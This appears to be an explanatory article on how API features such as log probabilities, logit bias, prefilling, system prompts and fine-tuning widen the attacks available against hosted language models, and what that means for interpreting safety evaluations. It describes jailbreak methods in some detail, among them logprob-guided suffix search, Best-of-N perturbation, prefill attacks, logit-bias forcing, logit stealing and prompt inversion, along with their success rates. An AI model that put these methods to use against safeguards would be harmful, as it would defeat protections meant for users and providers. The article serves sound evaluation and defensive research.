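# How API features change the threat model of an AI safety evaluation

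## How a hosted model is reached, and what a threat model is

A hosted language model is one that a company runs on its own servers and lets other people use over the internet. Some people use it through a finished product, such as a chat website. Others write programs that send it requests through an application programming interface (API), a published set of requests that the company's servers accept and answer. The company is the provider, and whoever sends a request is the caller. The interface is everything a caller may read, write, set or retrain.

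The same model can be offered through very different interfaces. A visitor to a chat website can type a message and read the reply. A programmer with an API account may also be able to write standing instructions, choose how random the output is, rewrite earlier parts of the conversation or see the probability the model assigned to each word. Most of these features exist for ordinary commercial reasons, but they also give an attacker more options. Anyone who tests whether a model is safe must therefore first decide which attacker to consider and which interface that attacker can use. A threat model is the written statement of that decision.

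### From text to a sampled token

A request begins as text. The provider's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. From the whole sequence the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, that is, a raw score for that token as the next one. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of token i is

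pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and with T equal to 1, the exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The software draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again for the next token. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Because the draw is random, the same request can bring a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

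The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities (the log probabilities, or logprobs) are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and the gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits. So a caller who can read log probabilities at temperature 1 knows the logits, except for one constant added to all of them.

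Temperature stretches or shrinks those gaps before the softmax. For the same three tokens:

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, lists a temperature range of 0 to 2. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest logit. An evaluator who tests only at 0 will miss unlikely but possible replies, and an attacker who can raise the temperature will get them more often.

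### Roles, hidden reasoning and a history the caller can edit

Chat models take their input as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. The system message contains the system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the developer (a customer who builds an application on the hosted model). User messages contain what the end user types, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. Many APIs add a tool role for the output of programs the model can call, such as a web search.

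Providers divide the top of this list differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets the caller write the system prompt. OpenAI reserves system messages for itself and gives developers a separate role just below, as described in its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under the spec, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and assistant messages, tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

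The model is trained to rank the system prompt above user messages. The provider's software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, separated by special markers, and the model computes its logits from the whole sequence. Nothing in that computation prevents a sentence in a user message from outweighing one in the system prompt.

Many current models also generate reasoning before the answer. This reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. OpenAI bills for these tokens and reports their number, but shows the caller a summary at most. Anthropic does much the same. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that it withholds raw reasoning because the reasoning may contain content that breaks OpenAI's rules for the model, and because competitors could use it. The caller may therefore see only a small part of what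 the model produced.

With these services, the conversation is usually stored on the caller's machine. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an API that is stateless by default, meaning it carries nothing over from one request to the next, so the caller sends the full history every time. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests in the same way. The caller can change the history before sending it, and the model has no other record to check it against. Both companies openly permit such changes. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and OpenAI accepts assistant messages that its models never generated.

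Hidden reasoning complicates this arrangement because the caller has to send that back too. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains how providers handle this. The provider encrypts the reasoning so that the caller can neither read nor alter it, and the caller returns it with the next request so that the model can continue from it. For some accounts and models, Anthropic's API also returns an error if the caller has changed the system prompt, the tools or the messages that came before a block of reasoning. But the caller can drop the block and send the edited history without it, so the check protects the reasoning more than the history.

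Both providers can also store the conversation themselves. Anthropic has a trial feature for this, and OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* describes a similar one. This saves honest developers some work, but it does not constrain an attacker who can still send the history by hand.

Five features give callers powers beyond sending a message and reading the reply:

- Log probabilities let the caller read the odds the model gave to the tokens it produced and to their nearest rivals.
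- Logit bias lets the caller add a number to a chosen token's logit before sampling, which makes that token more or less likely.
- Prefilling lets the caller write the model's words, either the opening of its current reply, which the model then continues (partial-turn prefill), or complete earlier replies that it never wrote (full-turn prefill).
- The system prompt lets the caller instruct the model from above the conversation.
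- A fine-tuning endpoint lets the caller retrain the model, or more exactly a private copy of it, on data the caller uploads.

Anthropic uses the word "prefill" only for an opening that the model continues, which is worth knowing when reading its documentation.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. *The Trojan Example* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse), specifies all five. The attacker is a malicious API user who wants specific harmful content. They know nothing about the model's architecture, weights or tokenizer, though they may know part of the system prompt. They can send the model text and read the text it returns. They have their own small model to help write prompts, and don't need a large cluster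 of processors.

Researchers call an attacker of this sort "black-box", because they cannot access the model's internals, but the term covers different interfaces in different papers. In *TASO* (2025), black-box access includes the log probabilities of the top tokens, up to 20 of them for OpenAI's GPT models. *The Trojan Example* allows only text output. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) limits its black-box attacker to a single user message, but lets them set the temperature and the maximum length of the reply. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), one black-box query may contain several turns, each with its role label, which is much more than a message typed into a chat box. To judge whether an attack would work on a particular service, a reader needs to know what the attacker could send, set and read.

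*Involuntary In-Context Learning* describes its attacker as the minimal adversary, but *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) assumes a weaker one, who can submit one text prompt and cannot change the system instructions, the sampling settings or any earlier turn. That is close to the access a person has with a chat window and no API account.

The number of queries an attacker can make tends to get less attention than the attacker's access, although it can matter as much. *ContextualJailbreak* sets a maximum number of queries for each harmful request, and so does *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), whose attacker cannot read token probabilities. The limit matters because repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If one attempt works with probability 0.01, and attempts are independent, then at least one of 100 attempts works with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.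 Real attempts are not independent. The attacker in *Diagnose Before You Refine* uses a second model to rewrite the prompt after each failure and a judge model to score the replies, which should do better than blind repetition. However, some requests may fail however often the attacker tries. An attack success rate (the share of harmful requests in a test set that an attack gets answered) therefore means little unless the reader knows the query limit and which judge scored the replies.

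Some threat models also describe the defender. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies function calling, in which a model returns a structured instruction for a program to execute instead of prose. The defender in its threat model aims to keep harmful content out of every output, including function-call arguments and later replies influenced by a conversation history the caller wrote, so filtering only the prose would not be enough.

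### Four attackers

The end user reaches the model through a developer's product. The developer has already written the system prompt and chosen the settings, and the end user normally gets only a text box. An attacker in this position wants the model to produce something that the provider or the developer has forbidden.

An attacker with a developer's API account can use the features that come with it, including the system prompt, sampling settings, conversation history and perhaps fine-tuning. *The Trojan Example* treats a web chat portal and a developer API as one standard interface. This is fine for attacks that use only text, but in general it leaves out most of what a developer can do. The attacking developer and the attacking user may also be the same person. OpenAI notes in the Model Spec that some developers are their own end users, and that the model cannot tell whether a separate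 end user exists. A lone attacker with an account can therefore write both the developer's instructions and the user's request, and make each support the other.

A third party may attack without an account, so the provider cannot ban them. This attacker plants text where a model will read it, such as in a web page or an email, and hopes the model will treat it as an instruction. The victim is usually the user the model is working for. The attacker sets no parameters and may never see a reply. OpenAI's rule that tool output and quoted text carry no authority is aimed at this case, and Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision lists third-party manipulation as a separate category of risk.

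The fourth attacker wants to copy the model or learn its secrets, and may never ask for anything harmful. In *Just Ask* (2026), the attacker tries to extract a system prompt, knowing only that a language model sits behind a chat API and working within rate limits and costs. The paper counts an extraction as successful when repeated attempts agree, both within one method and across methods. Agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with the real prompt, which an outsider seldom has. Other attackers try to recover the model's parameters, or collect its outputs to train an imitation. Refusal training offers little protection against these attacks, since each request can look harmless. The attacker's success depends on how much information each reply reveals and how many replies the attacker can get.

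### Three kinds of evaluation

Evaluators ask three different questions about a model, and each calls for its own interface.

Some safety evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Refusals interfere with this measurement because they don't show whether the model could have answered. Capability evaluators therefore do best with more access than the public has. They may want the model without the classifiers, monitoring and fallback models used in deployment, and they may want to fine-tune it or write the start of its replies.

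An evaluation can also test whether the safeguards hold. Safeguards are everything meant to stop misuse: refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, account checks and bans. For this, evaluators need the system as customers get it, with every feature the attacker in the threat model would have. The model on its own lacks most of the safeguards, and evaluators who use only a chat window can't try most of what a hostile developer could do.

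The remaining question is how the model tends to behave when nobody is forcing it, for example whether it follows its instructions or misleads its users. Testing this requires realistic inputs in the message roles the model encounters in use, and any feature that dictates the output can spoil the test. OpenAI has built such a test set from the Model Spec, with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. Each prompt is a short conversation with a rubric for judging the reply, and may include system, developer, user, assistant or tool messages. When a prompt includes an assistant message, the model's answer builds on an earlier reply that OpenAI may have written for it.

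## Why an evaluation result holds only for the interface it assumed

Evaluators test safeguards by searching for ways to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests, and they stop when they run out of time, money or ideas. If nothing works, they have learned something about the attacks they tried and perhaps about similar ones, but nothing about attacks they had no means of trying.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

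1. A safety test searches a set of possible attacks within a budget.
2. The interface fixes which attacks are in the set.
3. An extra feature can only enlarge the set, so the attacker's best option never gets weaker.
4. A pass is therefore no evidence about attacks that need a feature the test lacked.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) shows how an interface can determine what an audit tests. Eight of its written auditing instructions depended on partial-turn prefill, which only Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted among the target models. The researchers dropped those eight for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which left 149. This was sensible, since callers could not prefill those four models either. But if a provider later enabled prefill for one of them, the audit would not show what behavior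 the eight dropped instructions might elicit.

### The argument's origin in image recognition

The reasoning comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that an attacker designs to make a classifier err. Many published defences against them looked strong in their inventors' tests but then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the particular defence in mind. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number of failed defences at over 50. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes adaptive attacks developed against thirteen defences to check whether the original tests had been adequate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a threat model should settle, including aspects of the interface such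 as whether the attacker may query the model and what type of output comes back.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned these lessons into general advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They define robustness as a worst case, the greatest loss an attacker can cause by changing the input within a stated limit. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate an average easily, but not a worst case. In their example, a system fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker who is looking for it may find it directly.

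Threat models for images usually limit how far the attacker may alter the pixels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models have no such natural limit, because any input might produce harmful text. That leaves the interface and the budget as the main constraints on the attacker.

### Why the best attack never gets weaker

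Let A(I, b) be the set of attacks that a caller can carry out through interface I with budget b. An attack here means a complete procedure, including what to try first and when to give up. Let S(a) be the attack success rate of attack a. The attacker's best result is

V(I, b) = max S(a), taken over all a in A(I, b).

Now let interface J offer everything in I and one more feature, with the model and its safeguards unchanged. Then:

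- Every attack in A(I, b) is also in A(J, b), because a caller with J can leave the new feature alone.
- The maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any part of it, so V(J, b) ≥ V(I, b).

The two sides may be equal, since some features are useless to an attacker. The same proof applies to an attacker with a larger budget or more knowledge of the system.

Evaluators observe F(I, b), the success rate of the best attack they found, and never V(I, b) itself. F(I, b) can't exceed V(I, b) but may be far below it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the related point that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

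### What carries over from the test to the product

If the tested interface T is broader than the deployed interface D, then V(D, b) ≤ V(T, b), so if a thorough search of T found little, there is little to find in D. An attack that succeeded in T may not matter to the product, however, because it may depend on a feature that D lacks. If T is narrower than D, any attack that worked in the test is also available in the product. A clean test result may not hold for the product, because V(D, b) can be high even when V(T, b) is low.

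| Tested interface, compared with the deployed one | If the test found no working attack | If the test found a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Broader | The pass carries over, as far as the search was thorough | The failure carries over only if the attack can do without the extra features |
| Narrower | The pass does not carry over | The failure carries over |
| Each has a feature the other lacks | The pass does not carry over | The failure carries over only if the attack uses shared features |

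The table applies when the budget and safeguards are the same in testing and deployment. If a model is tested without its classifiers and monitoring, attacks are easier than in deployment, much as they are when the test interface is broader than the deployed one. In both cases, a pass is more likely to hold in deployment than a failure.

In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the model. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness in such a test implies robustness to attackers with less access, "but not the other way around".

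Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, unlearn hazardous biology, producing 65 models at various stages of training. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that change only the prompt and six tampering attacks that alter the model's activations or weights. One unlearning method, representation rerouting, cut the score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would get. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though a customer with a fine-tuning endpoint could have recovered nearly all of it.

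The same experiment tests whether a pass under broad access carries over to prompt-only access. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with an unpublished prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The exceptions don't contradict the proof, because an attacker who can fine-tune a model can also leave it unchanged and send the prompt. The fine-tuning runs on those models had missed the best attack available. These results come from one small model family, and the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

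The exceptions suggest running the narrow attacks as well and counting a request as answered if any attack got it answered. Carlini and colleagues recommend this scoring method. If one attack works on three requests out of ten and another works on three different ones, each scores 30%, but an attacker who uses both gets 60% of the requests answered.

Broad access can make an evaluation's results less relevant to how the system will be used, though. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits by arguing that their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A company deciding whether to open a chat website wants to know what can go wrong through that website, and a list of failures that all require fine-tuning won't help it find out.

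### The budget, and why feedback shortens the search

Suppose an attack works once in a thousand tries, and the tries are independent. Over 1,000 tries the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The earlier example, with a 1% chance and 100 tries, gave the same answer because, for small chances, only the product of the chance and the number of tries matters. An evaluator who stops after 100 tries has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who can make 10,000 tries is almost certain to get one.

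An evaluator who makes as many tries as the attacker can still miss an attack that will probably work. If each try has a 0.3% chance of success, an evaluator who makes 1,000 tries has about a 5% chance of seeing no successes, and an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out an attack that works within a given budget, evaluators need either more tries than the attacker or a better way of choosing them.

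*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on models that are now old. The method sends the same harmful request many times with small random changes, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, until one version gets an answer. On 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered try succeeded 0.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 41% with up to 100 varied tries per request and 78% with up to 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 tries per request reached 50% and cost $9. The researchers also switched off an optional safety filter in Google's Gemini API, a setting that is also part of the interface, because anyone misusing the model would do the same.

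The formula that gives 63% assumes that every request has the same chance of success per try, but in practice requests differ. If half the requests have a 0.2% chance per try and the other half can never succeed, the average chance is still 0.1%, but the success rate after 1,000 tries is about 43%. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted their data and used it to predict the results of 10,000 tries from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law, so extrapolating from a small number of tries to a large one needs some caution.

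Tries must also differ from one another. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the differences can come from randomness in how the attacker writes the request or from randomness in the model or its defences. If an evaluator sends one fixed prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, the 1,000 tries amount to little more than one. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of tries.

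An attacker who gets feedback needs far fewer tries. A lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and somebody who learns only whether it opened may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough. Likewise, an attacker who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the last change to the prompt helped, but one who also sees the model's output probabilities can.

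Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured this for an image classifier in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). The attacker wanted the classifier to give an image a particular wrong label. If the attacker could see the probabilities of all labels, they could add random noise to the image, check whether that label became more likely, and combine many such measurements to estimate how to change the image.

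| What the attacker could read | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

With the probabilities hidden, the median attack needed more than 200 times as many queries, but attacks succeeded almost as often. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that one commercial image service charged at the time, the median attack would have cost about $28 with full probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone. In a test limited to 100,000 queries, the median attack would have succeeded with full probabilities but not with labels alone.

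Steering instead raises the chance that each try succeeds. If a feature lifts that chance from 0.1% to 5%, 20 tries are about as likely to produce a success as 1,000 were before. Hughes and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined their random changes with many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long run of invented exchanges before the request. They then needed 274 tries instead of 6,000 to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

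### Features that imitate one another

Removing an API feature often doesn't stop an attack that uses it, because the attacker can get much the same effect another way. When Ilyas and colleagues had no access to a classifier's probabilities, they queried many noisy copies of the image and used the fraction that received the target label as a substitute score.

Logit bias can imitate prefilling. In the three-token example with logits 2, 1 and 0, adding 100 to the lowest logit makes that token almost certain. A caller can therefore dictate the next token, ask for a reply one token long, add the token to the text and call again with a new bias. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) explains that the bias stays the same throughout a generation, so forcing a changing sequence takes a new call for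 every token. Each call also resends all the text so far, so the cost grows with the square of the length. This makes a long document expensive to force, but the few words at the start of a reply can be forced cheaply. An opening of 20 tokens takes 20 calls, which send the prompt 20 times and resend forced tokens 190 times in all.

Logit bias imitates prefilling imperfectly. The caller has to return the forced tokens as part of the prompt, as *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) describes for a related purpose, and a chat service may label them as someone else's words or as a finished message. The model may then treat them differently from the opening of a message it is still writing. A test without prefilling therefore doesn't show what prefilling would do, and a provider that removes prefilling but keeps logit bias has not removed all of prefilling's effects.

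Structured output is another partial substitute. Developers use it to make a model reply in a fixed format, which the software enforces by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. The caller who writes the format therefore partly controls which tokens can appear. According to *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025), OpenAI and Google offer the feature through their APIs.

Logit bias can weakly imitate even fine-tuning. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned a single list of biases, one for each token in the vocabulary, and added it at every step without changing the weights. They sampled replies, scored them, and raised the biases of tokens that tended to lead to good scores. The biased models did better than the originals on mathematics and reasoning tests. The researchers also proved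 a lower bound on the improvement. The bound subtracts a penalty for using the same biases everywhere, which grows in proportion to how much the ideal correction varies with context and to the square root of the reply's length. Their aim was useful adaptation, not attack, and a hosted service may accept far fewer biases than the method uses. OpenAI's limit was 300 tokens when *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) described it.

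Cohen and colleagues' method also needs the probabilities of the sampled tokens, so it combines a feature for writing with one for reading. Such combinations can do what neither feature does alone. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used logit bias and a short list of top log probabilities to recover the model's entire set of logits. An evaluator who tests each feature separately will miss attacks like this, which are possible only when both features are present.

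### Labels for an evaluator's access

In the jailbreak papers, "black-box" covered several different interfaces. The best-known finer labels come from Casper and colleagues. With black-box access, auditors send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. A table in their paper lists the access each technique needs; attacks guided by token probabilities, for example, need at least grey-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless the auditors disclose what access they had, and that auditors with black-box access can't study input and output filters separately from the model.

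Even these labels differ between papers. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning requires white-box access or an equivalent that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues' table has no row for prefilling, logit bias or the system prompt. It ranks access mainly by how much of the model's internals auditors can see, while these features concern what a caller can write.

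Later work supports the same general conclusion. *Expanding External Access* adds that deployment safeguards can hide a model's true capabilities, and that rate limits can leave evaluators with too few samples for reliable statistics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends black-box access at a minimum, preferably with adjustable settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. It also reports that outside evaluators often get no more than this, and at the developer's discretion.

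### Objections to the premises

A larger set of attacks is harder to search, which limits how much a pass under broad access shows. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker who can change the model's weights is strictly more powerful than one who can only change the input, but that evaluators find this attacker harder to test against. There are often a thousand times as many dimensions to search and more settings to get wrong. An evaluator who spreads a fixed effort over more features may well find less, which lowers F, the best result found, but does not change V. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a sign of a faulty search when attackers with full access do worse than attackers with less.

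*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how wrong a search can be. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. With attacks adapted to each defence, they got above 90% against most of them. Two of the defences try to stop a model from obeying instructions planted in the text it reads. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The adaptive search took more effort but needed no new interface feature. Any pass therefore depends heavily on how thorough the search was, which outsiders may seldom check. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* argues that the cost of running large models will make independent re-tests rarer than they were for image classifiers.

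A provider may also add monitoring when it adds a feature. If the monitoring screens only calls that use the new feature, an attacker can avoid it by not using the feature, so the best attack is no weaker than before. If it screens every call, old attacks may stop working and V may fall. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it compares two interfaces to the same system, and here the provider has changed the system. The evaluators then need to test again, because their old results describe the earlier safeguards.

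Finally, some attackers don't need the hosted model. They can download and retrain an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) puts the best of these only several months behind the best closed models. Their availability affects how much harm a hosted model's safeguards prevent, which matters for policy, but it doesn't change what a test of the hosted model has established. Attackers can also use open models against hosted ones, by developing a prompt with full access to an open model's internals and then sending it to a closed model. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Evaluators who want to know what a text-only attacker can do should therefore let their own testers use open models too.

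## Log probabilities: what reading the model's odds gives attackers and auditors

A caller who requests log probabilities gets the ordinary reply with a log probability for each token, and usually a short list of the most likely alternatives with theirs. Sneiderman (2026) notes in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* that OpenAI's list stops at 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of more than 200,000.

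Many services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. Anthropic doesn't offer them to the public. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models return them, but support varies among its newer models. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned a list of alternative tokens. GPT-5.2 returned the chosen token's log probability but gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 did the same in one test, though a later post reports that it returned a full list of 20 alternatives.

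### Why a graded number speeds up a search

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request, and the chance that its reply opens with a compliant word is 0.01%. An attacker makes small changes to the prompt until the chance is 1%. If the first word of a refusal takes all the remaining probability, the numbers are:

| Prompt | Chance of the compliant word | Its log probability | Log probability of the refusal's first word |
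|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01% | −9.21 | −0.0001 |
| After some changes | 0.1% | −6.91 | −0.0010 |
| After more changes | 1% | −4.61 | −0.0101 |

At temperature 0 the model refuses all three prompts every time, and at temperature 1 it refuses the third 99 times in 100. An attacker who sees only the text would miss this progress, but one who reads the log probabilities can keep each change that makes compliance more likely and build on it.

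The attacker could also estimate the chance of a compliant opening by sampling replies, but that would take many more queries. Suppose a change to the prompt doubles the chance from 0.01% to 0.02%. The attacker would need about 120,000 replies to each prompt, with about 12 compliant openings expected from the first and 24 from the second, for the difference to reach two standard errors. With log probabilities, the doubling appears as a rise of 0.69 after one query to each prompt, or after a few if the numbers are noisy.

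An attacker can track a compliant word's probability only if the word is on the list the API returns, and a model that starts with a compliant word can still refuse in the next sentence.

### The 2024 attack on GPT and Claude models

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes an attack that uses log probabilities. Each prompt combined a template that set rules for the form of the reply, the harmful request and a 25-token suffix that didn't need to make sense. A program changed a few neighboring tokens of the suffix at random, sent the prompt again and kept the change only if the log probability of a compliant first word rose. It could repeat this up to 10,000 times per request, with up to ten fresh starts. For harder requests, it began with a suffix that had worked on an easier one, which the researchers call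 self-transfer. The attack needs neither the model's weights nor a second model to write prompts.

The test set was 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. GPT-4 graded the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply scored 10 out of 10.

| Model | Template alone | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% |
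| Gemma-7B | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with a template written for it | 72% | 100% |

The template alone succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo, so log probabilities played no part. They mattered most on GPT-4 Turbo and the open models. On GPT-4o, the standard template had a 0% success rate, and adding the search helped little until the researchers wrote a better template.

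Anthropic returned no log probabilities, so the researchers couldn't run the search on Claude. Instead, they sent Claude suffixes they had found on GPT-4. The attack success rate was 100% on Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% on Claude 3 Haiku and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0% on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. So OpenAI's log probabilities helped attackers against another company's models. Prefilling, which Anthropic offered, reached 100% on all six models, though on Claude 2.1 it took up to 100 restarts and the judge wrongly counted several replies as successful attacks.

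The gap between the table's two columns probably overstates what the log probabilities contributed. The search also used many more queries, and Hughes and colleagues found with GPT-4o that extra queries help even attackers who get no feedback. The judge is another weak point, since Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score doesn't always mean the content would help an attacker.

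The search succeeded even though its signal was noisy. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, the log probabilities still varied. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a server processes requests in batches, so other people's requests slightly affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different processors.

These success rates were measured on models that are now old, and the search is harder to run on many of their successors. Those models produce hidden reasoning that varies from run to run and affects the log probability of the first visible word, so that probability is a poor guide for the search. Requests for log probabilities from OpenAI's original GPT-5 models return an error that cites reasoning.

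Providers have also added classifiers outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions of one model. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead. This happened in over half of the conversations in one set of Anthropic's misuse tests. The first word's log probability reflects how likely the model is to comply, so an attacker can't use it to learn about the classifier.

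Neither change makes refusals harder to break by guided search, so an evaluator can't infer from either one how well a current model would resist it if the provider enabled log probabilities.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

Next-token probabilities also contain information about the preceding text. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Language Model Inversion*, a paper presented at ICLR 2024. They swapped one word for a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Far from the swap, the probabilities of the most likely tokens hardly changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed.

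To recover prompts from these traces, the researchers ran 2.33 million instructions through Llama-2 7B and recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 possible next tokens. They then trained a smaller model, with 222 million parameters, to reproduce each instruction from those probabilities. The prompts were short, at most 64 tokens.

On instructions it had not seen in training, the method recovered 27% exactly from the base model and 23% from the chat model. Many other guesses were close. The F1 score, which combines the share of guessed tokens that were right with the share of true tokens found, was 78 out of 100 for the base model and 76 for the chat model. On programming prompts from outside the training collection, the method's exact recovery from the chat model fell to 8%. The researchers also tried 20 hand-written requests for the prompt. The best request recovered 37% exactly from the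 base model, more than the method did, but none of the requests recovered any prompt exactly from the chat model.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. A model computes its logits from an internal vector h, which has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. The logit of token i is wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is a fixed vector for that token. Subtracting the log probability of some reference token r removes the constant that all the log probabilities share:

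log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

If h has D entries, then D suitable differences contain all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cuts the number of log probabilities needed from 100,277 to about 4,600. Needing fewer values per token let the researchers use log probabilities from many successive tokens of the reply, which matters because some parts of a prompt influence the output only later.

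Using up to 64 tokens of the reply, they recovered 51% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method based on probabilities. On programming prompts, they recovered 60%, compared with 17%. Results were weaker on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, at 33% and 22%, perhaps because its safety and instruction training was more thorough.

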